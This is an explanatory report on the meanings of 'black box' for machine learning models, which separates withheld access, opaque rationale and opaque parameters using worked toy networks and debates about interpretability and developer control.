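# What "Black Box" Means for Machine Learning Models: Hidden Reasons and Meaningless Numbers

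## Trained models and the older meaning of "black box"

In machine learning, a "black box" is a model whose outputs people can see and use, although they cannot say how the model arrives at them. The phrase can mean that nobody can extract the reasons by which the model sorts its inputs, or that the numbers stored inside it mean nothing to a person who reads them. Engineers used the phrase earlier with a third meaning, a device that the observer cannot open. To tell these meanings apart, a reader needs to know what a trained model consists of.

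### Three classifiers

A classifier is a program that takes a description of a case and assigns the case to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" and "not spam" for an email. The description is a list of numbers, the input variables. Suppose a hospital wants to sort arriving patients into "urgent" and "routine" by two input variables, body temperature in degrees Celsius and pulse in beats per minute. (The figures below are illustrative and have no medical standing.)

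A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. For example, the first question might be whether a patient's temperature is above 38. If it is, the class is "urgent". If not, the next question is whether the temperature is below 36, and if it is, the class is also "urgent". Otherwise, the last question is whether the pulse is above 120, where yes leads to "urgent" and no to "routine". A patient with a temperature of 35 is classed as urgent after two questions, and a nurse could follow the whole route on paper. In practice, a program finds the questions and thresholds from past cases. *Decision Trees*, a page in the manual of the widely used software library scikit-learn, lists trees as simple to understand and interpret, though deeper trees have more complex rules.

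A linear model multiplies each input variable by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and compares the total with zero:

score = 2 × temperature + 0.1 × pulse − 86

A patient at 39 degrees with a pulse of 100 scores 2, which is above zero and therefore urgent. A patient at 37 degrees with a pulse of 70 scores −5, which is routine. But a dangerously cold patient, at 35 degrees with the same pulse, scores −9 and is also classed as routine. Changing the weights would not fix this, because at any given pulse the score at 37 degrees is exactly halfway between the scores at 35 and 39. A linear model that flags patients at both 35 and 39 degrees must therefore also flag a healthy patient at 37 with the same pulse.

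A neural network gets round this by computing several such sums and putting a bend in each. Its basic element is the unit, or neuron, which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through an activation function. Google's *Neural networks*, a lesson in the company's machine learning course, writes the value of a unit as σ(w · x + b), where x is the list of incoming numbers, w the weights, b the constant and σ the activation function. A common choice of σ is ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), which turns negative values into zero and leaves all others as they are. Units stand in layers, and each layer takes its numbers from the layer before. For the hospital, one layer of two units between the input variables and the final score is enough:

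unit 1 = ReLU(temperature + 0.05 × pulse − 42)

unit 2 = ReLU(−temperature + 0 × pulse + 36)

score = unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 − 0.5

| Patient | Linear model | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 °C, pulse 100 | 2, urgent | 2 | 0 | 1.5, urgent |
| 37 °C, pulse 70 | −5, routine | 0 | 0 | −0.5, routine |
| 35 °C, pulse 70 | −9, routine | 0 | 1 | 1.5, urgent |

As Google points out, linear operations on linear operations are still linear. Without ReLU, the three lines would reduce to a single linear model, score = 0.05 × pulse − temperature + 29.5, which would assign all three patients to "routine".

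The layers between a model's input and output are called "hidden layers". The name can be misleading here, because "hidden" refers only to their position and doesn't mean that anyone has concealed them.

### Where the numbers come from

The small network contains nine numbers that stay the same for every patient, three in each hidden unit and three in the final score. These are its parameters. Textbooks call the multipliers weights and the added constants biases, but people often call all of them weights, and this report uses "weights" and "parameters" interchangeably. The values in the table's two unit columns are activations, which the network computes anew for each patient. A trained network's file stores its parameters but not its activations, which exist only while the network is processing an input. The thresholds of a tree and the weights of a linear model are also parameters.

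In the hospital example, a person chose the parameters to keep the arithmetic short, but nobody chooses the parameters of a real network. People choose its architecture, which specifies the number of units, their arrangement and the activation function, as *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) explains. The architecture defines a set of possible networks that share a structure but have different parameters. Training then selects one of these networks by setting the parameters.

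The learning algorithm sets the parameters by trial and correction. They start at random values, as in the tutorial *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026). The algorithm runs the network on past cases for which someone has recorded the correct class, and a formula called the loss measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. For every parameter, the algorithm works out whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the loss, then moves the parameter a little in that direction. It repeats this procedure, often a very large number of times, usually on a small random batch of cases each time. No one decides that a certain weight should be 0.05. The procedure requires only that the loss go down, so a weight need not stand for anything a person could name.

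The number of parameters rises quickly as networks grow. The tutorial describes a modest network with 26 input variables, five hidden layers of 11 units each and two outputs, which already has 792 weights and 57 biases. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have far more. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) lists the two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS as 21 billion and 117 billion parameters. These models can count as classifiers in a loose sense, since they compute a probability for every possible next fragment of a given text. They use some operations that the hospital example lacks, but each is still arithmetic that a person could in principle check by hand.

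### The sealed box

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), discussed the engineers' notion in full in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In the problem he describes, an engineer receives a sealed box with input terminals, to which he may apply any voltage or shock, and output terminals, where he may observe the results. He has to deduce what he can about the contents. According to Ashby, the problem sometimes arose literally, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight became defective and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it.

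The engineer has only a record of inputs and outputs over time, which Ashby called the protocol. He imagined the first entries for a box that had fallen from a flying saucer. At 11.18 the observer does nothing, and the box hums at 240 cycles a second. At 11.19 the observer flips a switch marked K, and the hum rises to 480. Ashby held that anything we can learn about the box must come from reworking this record.

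A long enough record may let the engineer predict the box's behavior without error, but he can still be ignorant of its wiring, because different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. Ashby gave the example of a box that conducts current if and only if two relays are both on. Two contacts in series would behave this way, but so would an indefinitely large number of other networks, a result he credited to Claude Shannon.

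The same holds for neural networks. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) gives an exact example, comparing a network of four units whose connections loop back on themselves with a chain in which signals travel one way only. The two networks have the same relation between input and output at the delay at which they respond, so an experimenter who only sets the input and reads the output at that delay cannot tell which network is in the box, however many trials they run. But the looped network scores 0.28 bits on a measure of how far a network's parts work as an integrated whole, while the chain scores zero. By recording from one interior unit, the experimenter can reach odds of 20 to 1 on which network it is after about 17 trials. Recording from all four units reduces that to about four trials.

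People who work with AI systems still use the engineers' vocabulary to describe what an outsider can examine. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), black-box access means seeing only the output for a given input, gray-box access means the provider also returns something extra, such as the output's probability, and white-box access means being able to inspect the internal workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) applies the terms to outside auditors and notes that audits of the leading systems had mostly relied on sending queries and observing the answers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) likewise equates a fully black-box model with a closed one, which takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text.

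In this sense, "black box" describes a relation between a system and an observer. The same language model is a black box to the customer who types questions into it and a white box to the engineers who store its parameters. The reason for the difference is usually commercial. Scientific American's *Why We Need to See Inside AI's Black Box* separates the learning algorithm, the training data and the finished model, any of which a developer can hide, and explains that developers often hide the model to protect their intellectual property. This report uses the term "withheld access" for cases where someone keeps the insides of a model from the observer. Withheld access can be a serious problem for someone refused a loan by a secret model, but it is technically easy to end because the owner can publish the file.

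### What is left when the secrecy goes

Jenna Burrell, a scholar of technology and society, distinguished three forms of opacity in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016). Much of the later discussion of opacity starts from this article. The first form is withheld access, where companies and states deliberately keep a system secret. They may want to protect a trade secret or stop people from gaming the system. The second is technical illiteracy, because most people lack the specialist skill of reading and writing code. The third comes from the character of learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. A learning algorithm optimizes a great many numbers at once, and the result need not match the way people reason or the meanings they look for.

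The division is useful in practice because each form needs a different remedy. Disclosure deals with secrecy, as can an auditor with privileged access when the owner has a fair claim to confidentiality. Education helps with technical illiteracy, and so does hiring someone who already has the training. These remedies don't work for Burrell's last form, because it remains even for an expert with access to the whole model.

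By Ashby's standard, a model with published weights and code is no longer a black box. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* reserves the term "open-weight" for models whose developers supply the complete weights, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. Anyone who has these and suitable hardware can read every parameter, compute every activation for any text, change a number and run the model again. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-OSS for download under a permissive license. The company did not publish how it trained the models, but the finished models can be inspected.

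People still call such models black boxes, for reasons unrelated to trade secrets. IBM's explainer *What is black box AI?* describes even open-source models as "ultimately black boxes" because users cannot interpret what happens within each layer while the model runs. Scientific American reports that researchers sometimes apply the label even to parts of a "glass box", a system whose algorithms, data and model are all open to view. Statisticians also use it for networks they could have trained on their own computers. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) traces the label to the difficulty of seeing each input variable's effect.

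Insiders describe neural networks in similar terms. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of a book that warns about advanced AI, quotes Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, as saying in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work". The page comes from campaigners with a case to make, but Gao works at an AI company, so a lack of access to the models is unlikely to explain his statement. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) contrasts neural networks with a mechanical clock, which one can open to watch the mechanism at work. Looking inside a neural network explains much less about how it works, as is also true of the weather or the brain.

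Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, call it "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" to describe engineered networks as black boxes that we can open only with difficulty. They argue that because people designed and built these networks, they know their mechanistic structure, their purpose and the function they are supposed to approximate. That is correct, and it is a fair complaint against anyone who presents a neural network as a natural mystery. But people chose the structure and purpose before training began, and the function is what they trained the network to approximate. Nobody chose the billions of values that training produced, even though we can read every one of them.

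The philosopher William McNeill had already stated this difficulty at a conference in Southampton. McNeill (2022) begins *Interpreting opacity* by observing that we know everything that goes on within artificial neural networks, and that we usually know their training data and design decisions too. Yet leading designers of these systems call them uninterpretable, inexplicable or opaque. If the designers are right, a person can see every part of a mechanism, run it at will, and still lack something that matters. "Black box" is then an odd name for the problem, since she can see inside the mechanism.

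## Two tests that separate the two claims

Someone who can see all of a network may still be unable to explain why it sorts its inputs as it does. Or she may be able to explain the sorting but not know what any of the stored numbers stands for. Each condition needs a definition and a test that someone could run.

A model's rationale is an explanation, in terms a person can use, of why it produces its outputs. A model has an opaque rationale if people cannot extract this explanation, however much of its internals they can see. It has opaque parameters if its stored numbers don't represent anything a person can name.

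Neither condition involves secrecy, though published definitions often include it. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) defines a black box as a function that is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. This definition covers opaque rationale and withheld access, but not opaque parameters.

The closest match in the research literature is in Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He called a model "simulatable" if a person can contemplate the whole model at once, and "decomposable" if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these notions. Philosophers have drawn other distinctions. For example, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarizes Boge's distinction between how a network learns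 and what it learns.

### Testing for a rationale

In one test, a person reads a short description of the model, then tries to predict its outputs for inputs she has not seen before and to say what change to an input would alter the output. For the hospital's decision tree, the description might be "urgent if the temperature is above 38 or below 36, or if the pulse is above 120". The tree passes because a nurse who has read this can say that a patient at 37.5 degrees with a pulse of 130 will be classed as urgent, and that the same patient would be routine with a pulse of 120 or less.

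Both halves of the test come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which objects that researchers judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also receive the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

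Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that people must predict the model's output whether or not that output is correct. Someone who knows what spam looks like can predict most of what a good spam filter will do without knowing anything about the filter, so their score would measure their knowledge of spam. The most informative inputs are the ones the model gets wrong, because people can't predict those outputs just by knowing the right answer.

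Another safeguard is to have the predictor guess twice, first without the explanation and then with it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the test this way to a model that answers questions about a given text. The predictor sees the original question, the model's answer, and a changed question about the same text, and guesses how the model will answer the changed question. The predictor then guesses again, this time also seeing an explanation of the model's original answer. Only the improvement between the two guesses counts in the explanation's favor.

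Scoring is hard because people draw different conclusions from the same explanation. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) gives the example of a model that was asked whether a monkey would outlive a human. The model answered no and explained that humans live for about 80 years on average. Readers might disagree about whether they can infer from this explanation how the model would answer for an elephant. To address this, the paper has readers judge whether the explanation logically entails an answer to the new question, and sets the question aside if it doesn't. An explanation's precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the reader's answer matches the model's. A vague explanation could entail very few answers and still have high precision, so precision is only meaningful alongside the paper's other measure, generality.

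*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reported that no known study had yet run the counterfactual half of the test on machine learning models. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) had come close. In its experiment, people worked out the outputs of decision trees, linear classifiers and neural networks by hand, then did so again for a slightly changed input. For the networks, participants got a worksheet with one page per layer, which required only arithmetic.

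A careful person could fill in that worksheet perfectly and still have no idea why the network gave its answer. Yet she would have simulated the model by Lipton's strictest standard, which requires that a person be able to step through every calculation in reasonable time. That standard is too lenient as a test for a rationale. Working through the sums only reproduces the model, and a complete copy of a model predicts all of its outputs without explaining any of them, so the description has to be short.

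How short is a matter of judgment, though a few sentences are usually short enough and a hundred pages are too long. Lipton conceded that "reasonable" time is subjective, but added that, given the limits of human cognition, the ambiguity "might only span several orders of magnitude". *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) says that a comprehensible model has to limit the number of factors it presents, since too many overwhelm the reader. The share of correct predictions is itself a useful result, so the test doesn't need a yes-or-no verdict.

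A pass is more conclusive than a failure, however. If people can use a description to predict the model's behavior well, an extractable rationale exists, because the description is one. Bad predictions count only against the description people used, since someone may later find a better one. Calling a model's rationale opaque therefore usually means that people have looked for one and not found it.

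### Testing the parameters

The test for parameters starts with a number in the model. A researcher says what the number stands for and predicts how changing it will affect the outputs, then changes it and runs the model. This deliberate change is called an intervention. It guards against explanations that are plausible but wrong, since people can assign a meaning to almost any number if nobody checks.

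The hospital's linear model, score = 2 × temperature + 0.1 × pulse − 86, passes easily. The 0.1 means that each heartbeat per minute adds a tenth of a point, so doubling it to 0.2 should add seven points for a patient with a pulse of 70. Calculating the score for such a patient at 37 degrees confirms this, as it rises from −5 to 2 and moves the patient from routine to urgent.

Lipton's notion of decomposability requires only the explanation, not the prediction, and the field did not settle on a way to measure it. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) found no prescribed method, so it asked people how a formula would behave as one of its variables moved within an interval. This is a reasonable substitute, but it tests people's understanding of the variables more than their understanding of the numbers attached to them.

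Even in a linear model, a weight is easy to misread as a measure of importance, because its size depends on the units of the input. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling, and says that if the parameter for age is much higher than the one for schooling, the model treats age as more important. But recording age in months instead of years would make its weight one-twelfth the size without changing any predictions. In the hospital model, the weight on temperature is 2 points per degree, which is 20 times the weight on pulse. If patients' temperatures range over about 6 degrees and their pulses over about 80 beats per minute, though, temperature can move the score only 1.5 times as much as pulse can (12 points versus 8).

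Lipton also pointed out that a model's weight linking flu risk to vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other input variables include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. A weight can therefore pass the parameter test, which concerns only its meaning inside the model, and still mislead anyone who takes it as a fact about vaccines.

The linear model's inputs are measured in degrees and heartbeats, and these units at least fix the scale for interpreting each weight, but nothing fixes that scale in a network's hidden layers.

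### A network with two inputs

Take two switches, each off (0) or on (1), and ask for an output of 1 if exactly one of them is on and 0 otherwise. No linear model can do this. For any linear model, the scores for "both off" and "both on" add up to the same total as the scores for the two mixed cases, so they can't both be low while the mixed scores are both high. A network with two hidden units manages it:

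h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2 × h2

The rule "the output is 1 when exactly one switch is on" is a sufficient rationale. A reader can use it to predict all four cases and to see that flipping either switch always changes the output.

The parameters also pass the test. The unit h1 counts the switches that are on. The −1 in h2 keeps h2 at zero until the count goes above one. The −2 in the last line cancels the count of two that h1 reaches when both switches are on. If these readings are right, changing the −2 to −1 should raise the output for "both on" from 0 to 1, so that the network outputs 1 whenever *at least* one switch is on. Changing the −1 in h2 to −2 instead should keep h2 at zero for every input, so that the network outputs the number of switches that are on, which is 0, 1 or 2. Both predictions are correct.

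Now multiply everything that goes into h1 by 0.37, and everything that goes into h2 by 2.9. Since ReLU only replaces negative numbers with zero, multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The change therefore makes h1 0.37 times as large as before and h2 2.9 times as large. To compensate, divide the weights in the last line by the same amounts: 1 ÷ 0.37 is about 2.703, and −2 ÷ 2.9 is about −0.690. The result is this network:

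h1 = ReLU(0.37 × x1 + 0.37 × x2)

h2 = ReLU(2.9 × x1 + 2.9 × x2 − 2.9)

y = 2.703 × h1 − 0.690 × h2

| Switches on | Original h1 | Original h2 | Original output | Rescaled h1 | Rescaled h2 | Rescaled output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.74 | 2.9 | 0 |

All four outputs are the same as before, apart from rounding errors of less than a thousandth, and the rationale is unchanged. But −0.690 means nothing by itself, because it depends on the 2.9s in the line above, which could have been any positive number. Raising −0.690 by one, to 0.310, makes the output for "both on" jump to 2.9, which nobody could predict from that number alone. Nothing in training favors the tidy version, and rescaling is only one of several ways to change a network's weights without changing its outputs.

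In a network this small, a patient reader can still work out what the rescaled weights do. The two weights into h1 are equal and there is no added constant, so h1 must be counting the switches that are on, in steps of 0.37. In h2 the constant cancels one of the weights, so the unit stays at zero until a second switch comes on. Since 0.37 × 2.703 is 1 and 2.9 × 0.690 is 2, the two units have the same roles as in the original network. She can now correctly predict that halving −0.690 will turn "exactly one" into "at least one". The rescaled network therefore passes the parameter test only if she may read its numbers together rather than one at a time.

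This is a mild case because rescaling makes the units harder to recognize, but each still does only one thing, and the model has only nine parameters, counting the constants that are zero. Still, the example shows that someone can make a model's numbers harder to read without making its behavior harder to explain, so the two conditions are not the same.

### Five hundred readable trees

The reverse is just as easy to arrange. Suppose the hospital has many more input variables and replaces its single decision tree with a forest of 500 trees, a common way to gain accuracy. Each tree applies at most six yes-or-no questions in a row and then outputs "urgent" or "routine", and the majority decides. A tree of this depth contains up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 questions, so the whole forest contains up to 31,500.

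Each of these questions is readable. One might be "Is the pulse above 112?", where 112 is a threshold in beats per minute. If someone changes it to 118, patients who reach this question with a pulse above 112 and no higher than 118 will take the other branch. This changes at most one of a patient's 500 votes, so the final class can change only for patients on whom the forest was almost evenly split. That is a good answer to the parameter test, and a reader could give a similar one for any threshold in the forest.

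But to find out by hand why the forest called this patient urgent, someone would have to answer up to 3,000 questions, six in each tree. At two seconds a question, that would take up to an hour and 40 minutes. The result would be a count such as "327 trees voted for urgent", which she couldn't use to predict the forest's answer for the next patient. Reading the whole forest at the same speed would take her 17 and a half hours, and she would then have to hold it all in her head. Lipton noticed that a tree can be large and still take little effort to use, and suggested that simulatability might need separate versions for size and effort.

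Several surveys make the same point in general terms. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) warns that simplicity alone is not enough, because a person couldn't work through a very large number of simple rules to reach the model's decision by thought. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) requires a model with explainable parts to be self-contained enough for a person to reason about as a whole. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* limits the depth of its standard decision trees so that people can understand them. This works for a single tree but doesn't make a model with 500 trees understandable.

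The usual ranking of model types by interpretability therefore doesn't work very well. The scikit-learn manual lists trees as simple to understand, whereas the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in a post on his blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* (2020), groups "trees and forests" with deep learning as uninterpretable, and each is right about some trees. Lipton had argued in 2016 that deep trees and unwieldy lists of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network, and in 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim asked whether all the models in a supposedly interpretable class are equally interpretable. The forest and the rescaled two-switch network support Lipton's argument, at least with regard to the rationale.

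None of this proves that the forest has no rationale. Perhaps its 500 votes nearly always agree with some three-line rule that nobody has thought to try. Until someone finds the rule, though, the forest belongs in the lower left of this table:

| | Readable parameters | Opaque parameters |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear rationale** | The hospital's single decision tree | The rescaled two-switch network, read one number at a time |
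| **Opaque rationale** | The forest of 500 trees | A large language model such as GPT-OSS |

The top right cell is the least secure, because a model leaves it once a patient reader works out what its numbers mean. A network trained to add numbers as on a clock face is a stronger example, since its task fits in a sentence but its weights took work to decipher. Some definitions rule this cell out. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* treats a simulatable model as one that is also decomposable, so nobody could understand the whole without being able to explain the parts. This makes sense if understanding the whole means working through the model's own calculations, but not if a short description is enough, as it usually is for someone who wants to know what a model will decide and why.

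The language model fails both tests for most of what it does. Its weights are public, but nobody can say what a weight picked at random represents, or briefly explain why the model produced one word rather than another.

### The two claims in print

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, gave an early and influential statement of the complaint in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990). He wrote that the most serious limitation of neural networks is the "Problem of Opacity", meaning that nothing outside a network can get at the knowledge stored in its coefficients. This complaint could be about either the rationale or the parameters, because a person would need that knowledge to explain the outputs and would have to look for it in the coefficients.

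The rest of the passage shows that Minsky had both claims in mind. He writes of networks that solve problems with massive combinations of elements, each of little significance by itself, which describes opaque parameters. But he also says that an observer could get around the problem by modeling the network from outside, forming hypotheses and testing them. A model that merely repeated the network would be useless to her, so she would do better with a rough one built from concepts she already has. Minsky suspected that parts of the human mind deal with one another in this way. An observer who used this method would obtain a rationale without reading any coefficients, so Minsky's essay contains a means of separating the two claims, although he used one name for both.

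He thought symbolic systems, which work with explicit rules and logical expressions, could have the same problem as networks, because they too can spread their knowledge over terms that mean little individually. Elsewhere in the essay he gives an example with four statements, A, B, C and D. Each term of the expression "AB or AC or AD or BC or BD or CD" is readable, but it takes a moment to see that the whole expression is true whenever at least two of the four statements are. Better notation reduces it to a single symbol. The forest is a larger example of the same problem, but here somebody has found the equivalent of the three-line rule.

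Minsky also expected opacity to eventually slow learning in large, uniform networks and keep them from solving problems beyond a certain complexity. That prediction has held up poorly, since the networks that now perform best are enormous and no easier to interpret. Opacity may hinder the people who study these networks, but it has not kept the networks from getting better at their tasks.

Later writers combined the two claims more closely. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, published by Luke Muehlhauser at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, collects several of their statements. In one, Rodvold (1999) writes that a neural network's intelligence lies in its weights, connections and other numerical settings, and that inspecting these generally tells developers little about "why a certain result is being produced". Rodvold moves from the numbers to the reasons as if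 reading the numbers were the only way to learn the reasons.

Kurd (2005), also quoted by MIRI, explicitly infers an opaque rationale from opaque parameters. Kurd says that a network's behavior is spread over weights and links that mean little to the people who look at them, and that *as a result* it is often not feasible to understand and predict completely what the network does. The two-switch network shows that this inference isn't valid in general, because its numbers lose their individual meaning while its behavior remains entirely predictable. Kurd only says "often", and the conclusion may well be true for large networks, but it would still need a separate argument.

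Some sources in Muehlhauser's collection make only one of the two claims. Li and Peng (2006) complain that the parameters of conventional networks "bear very little physical meaning", and the quoted passage doesn't mention hidden reasons. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2013) say that it may prove nearly impossible to understand why, or even how, a complicated network reached its judgment. That claim is about the network's reasons and doesn't mention its numbers. Muehlhauser also saw that a system with readable parts isn't necessarily transparent as a whole. He asked whether a logical system that is more transparent than its rival at 200 rules would still be so at 100,000.

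The ambiguity persists in more recent work. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines black boxes as systems that "hide their internal logic to the user". "Hide" suggests withheld access and "logic" suggests the rationale, but the definition doesn't mention the parameters. Rudner and Toner find the term "not quite right", since researchers understand the mathematical operations and can easily look at the parameter values. They say the difficulty is in seeing how millions or billions of numbers connect to concepts people care about, such as why a model mistakes a cat for a dog. But someone could explain that mistake without connecting the numbers to concepts, for example by discovering that the model calls any animal on a leash a dog.

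### Are neural networks "white boxes"?

In late 2023, the dispute over terminology became part of an argument about whether advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In an essay called "AI is easy to control", Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose put the risk at about 1%. They argued partly that neural networks are white boxes, whereas human brains are black boxes. Developers can observe and modify everything in a neural network, they wrote, so optimization algorithms can calculate exactly which changes to it would produce a desired change in behavior. The same would be possible for a brain's synapses if people had that kind of access to them, but without it parents and teachers have to rely on role models, rewards and punishments.

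Nate Soares of MIRI objected that there is a huge gap between having a network's weights and understanding what goes on inside it. Pope replied that the argument was about optimizers that adjust the weights directly, and that it had almost nothing to do with understanding because these optimizers work even if the person running them has no idea how the network functions.

The two-switch network shows what Pope meant. Suppose someone wants the rescaled version to report "at least one switch is on", and lets an optimizer adjust only the last weight. The optimizer will move it from −0.690 to about −0.345, where all four outputs are correct, and stop. Nobody needs to know what either number stands for. The network is a white box in this sense, and would be even if it failed both tests. Pope and Belrose used "white box" to mean what auditors call white-box access, together with the ability to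 train the weights, so Soares was denying a claim they hadn't made.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar view of the matter in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He was sick of the argument, and wished that everyone would stop using both terms and say what they meant. He offered two statements that he hoped all sides could accept:

- If a language model reliably answers "apple" and someone asks why it didn't say "banana", a satisfying intuitive answer might take decades of work. Ask the designers of an airplane why it pitches left in thin air, and they would find the answer far sooner.
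- Anyone who trains a language model can look at any of its billions of weights and activations, and can adjust the weights by further training. Nobody can do this with a brain, even a mouse's.

The first statement is that the model's rationale is opaque, and the second is that access to the model is complete. The two are compatible, and neither is about whether the weights mean anything, which nobody in this exchange needed to settle.

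The LessWrong post *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* defends the term "black box" by arguing that models are black boxes to people, though not to the algorithm that trains them. It compares what people can see of a model's workings by default to what they could see of an encrypted computation without the key. The distinction between people and the algorithm is sound, but the encryption comparison is too strong for small networks, since patient arithmetic was enough to decode the two-switch one. A commenter on the post groups trained networks with plant varieties and most drugs, which people also produce without being able to readily explain why they behave as they do.

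Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, rejected the term when he gave evidence to a Canadian parliamentary committee. "It's not a black box. It's a complex box," he said, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He said that nothing is hidden and it is very easy to look inside, but that working out what the system has learned takes much more effort. Bengio and the LessWrong post disagree about whether it is a black box, but they hardly differ about the facts. Bengio was more optimistic about explanations, and told the committee that for any particular decision it is very easy to find out which input variables mattered most and how they influenced the answer. If so, that provides part of a rationale, but it falls short of the test, because knowing what mattered for one applicant isn't enough to predict what the model will do with the next.

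Most of the dispute is about words, but people who agree that developers can adjust any weight and can't explain most outputs may still disagree about how much control the adjusting gives developers. With two switches there are only four possible inputs, so a person can check every one and be certain that the optimizer has done what she wanted. Doshi-Velez and Kim observe that for complex tasks nobody can list all the situations in which a system might fail. An optimizer can then make the outputs right on the cases people thought to include, but they need some other reason to expect good behavior on the rest. Pope and Belrose thought they had such reasons, even though they couldn't read the network. Byrnes held that neither of his two statements should, by itself, make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

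## Why single numbers in a neural network seldom mean anything

The rescaled two-switch network is hard to read because someone deliberately multiplied its weights by arbitrary numbers. The weights of a real network are usually much harder to read as soon as training ends, even though nobody does this to them.

### Training checks only the outputs

Training adjusts the network only to lower the loss, which depends only on the outputs. The hospital's records label each past patient urgent or routine, but they don't specify what the first hidden unit should compute. If a blend of high temperature, fast pulse and one ward's faulty thermometer lowers the loss, the unit may well compute that blend. Smolensky (1988) observed in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, an article about using neural networks as models of the mind, that hidden units are never "told" what their values should be,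 because they represent neither inputs nor outputs.

Training can still produce meaningful units. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) examined networks that classify or generate pictures of scenes, and found units that match the concept "tree", which nobody had taught the networks. Trees help to tell a park from a parking lot, so a unit that detects them can lower the loss. The lack of targets for hidden units explains why a weight isn't guaranteed to have a meaning, but it doesn't explain why so few weights have one.

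### Many sets of weights for one function

A task does not fix a network's weights, since networks with very different weights can produce the same outputs. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey the reasons in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*. In the strictest sense they consider, a symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same for every input.

The simplest symmetry is reordering. The units in a hidden layer have no natural order, because the next layer only adds up what it receives. Swapping two units doesn't change the function the network computes, as long as each keeps its incoming weights, its constant and its outgoing weights. A layer of 10 units therefore has 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 equivalent orders. So the seventh unit of one network may have nothing to do with the seventh unit of another, even if both learned the same task from the same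 data.

Rescaling, which made the two-switch network harder to read, works for any activation function σ that satisfies σ(αz) = ασ(z) for every positive number α, a condition given in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026). ReLU satisfies it, and since α can be any positive number, a ReLU network has infinitely many equivalents. Tanh, an older activation function that squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, does not satisfy it, but reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit leaves the outputs unchanged. Ten tanh units allow 1,024 combinations of signs, which together with the possible orders of the units make about 3.7 billion equivalent sets of weights.

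A patient reader can see through these changes, as with the two-switch network, because each unit keeps its job. Another symmetry does more damage because it mixes the units together. It applies where two linear steps follow each other with no activation function in between. Write the weights of the first step as a table of numbers, or matrix, W1, and those of the second as W2. Together the steps multiply the input by W2 × W1. Now take any matrix M that has an inverse, M⁻¹, which undoes whatever M does. Then

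W2 × W1 = (W2 × M⁻¹) × (M × W1)

and a network that uses the two matrices in parentheses as its weights has the same outputs as the original.

Suppose the first step computes two numbers for each patient. One, h1, is the number of degrees above 37, and the other, h2, is the number of heartbeats per minute above 70, divided by ten. The second step computes a score:

score = 3 × h1 + h2

Let M replace the two numbers with their sum and their difference:

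u1 = h1 + h2

u2 = h1 − h2

score = 2 × u1 + u2

For a patient at 39 degrees with a pulse of 100, h1 is 2 and h2 is 3, so the first version gives a score of 9. In the second version, u1 is 5 and u2 is −1, and the score is again 9. The two versions agree for every other patient too, but h1 measures fever and h2 measures a fast pulse, while u1 and u2 each mix the two. A reader can still make sense of a sum and a difference, but with thousands of units, M can turn each unit into a different blend of all the others.

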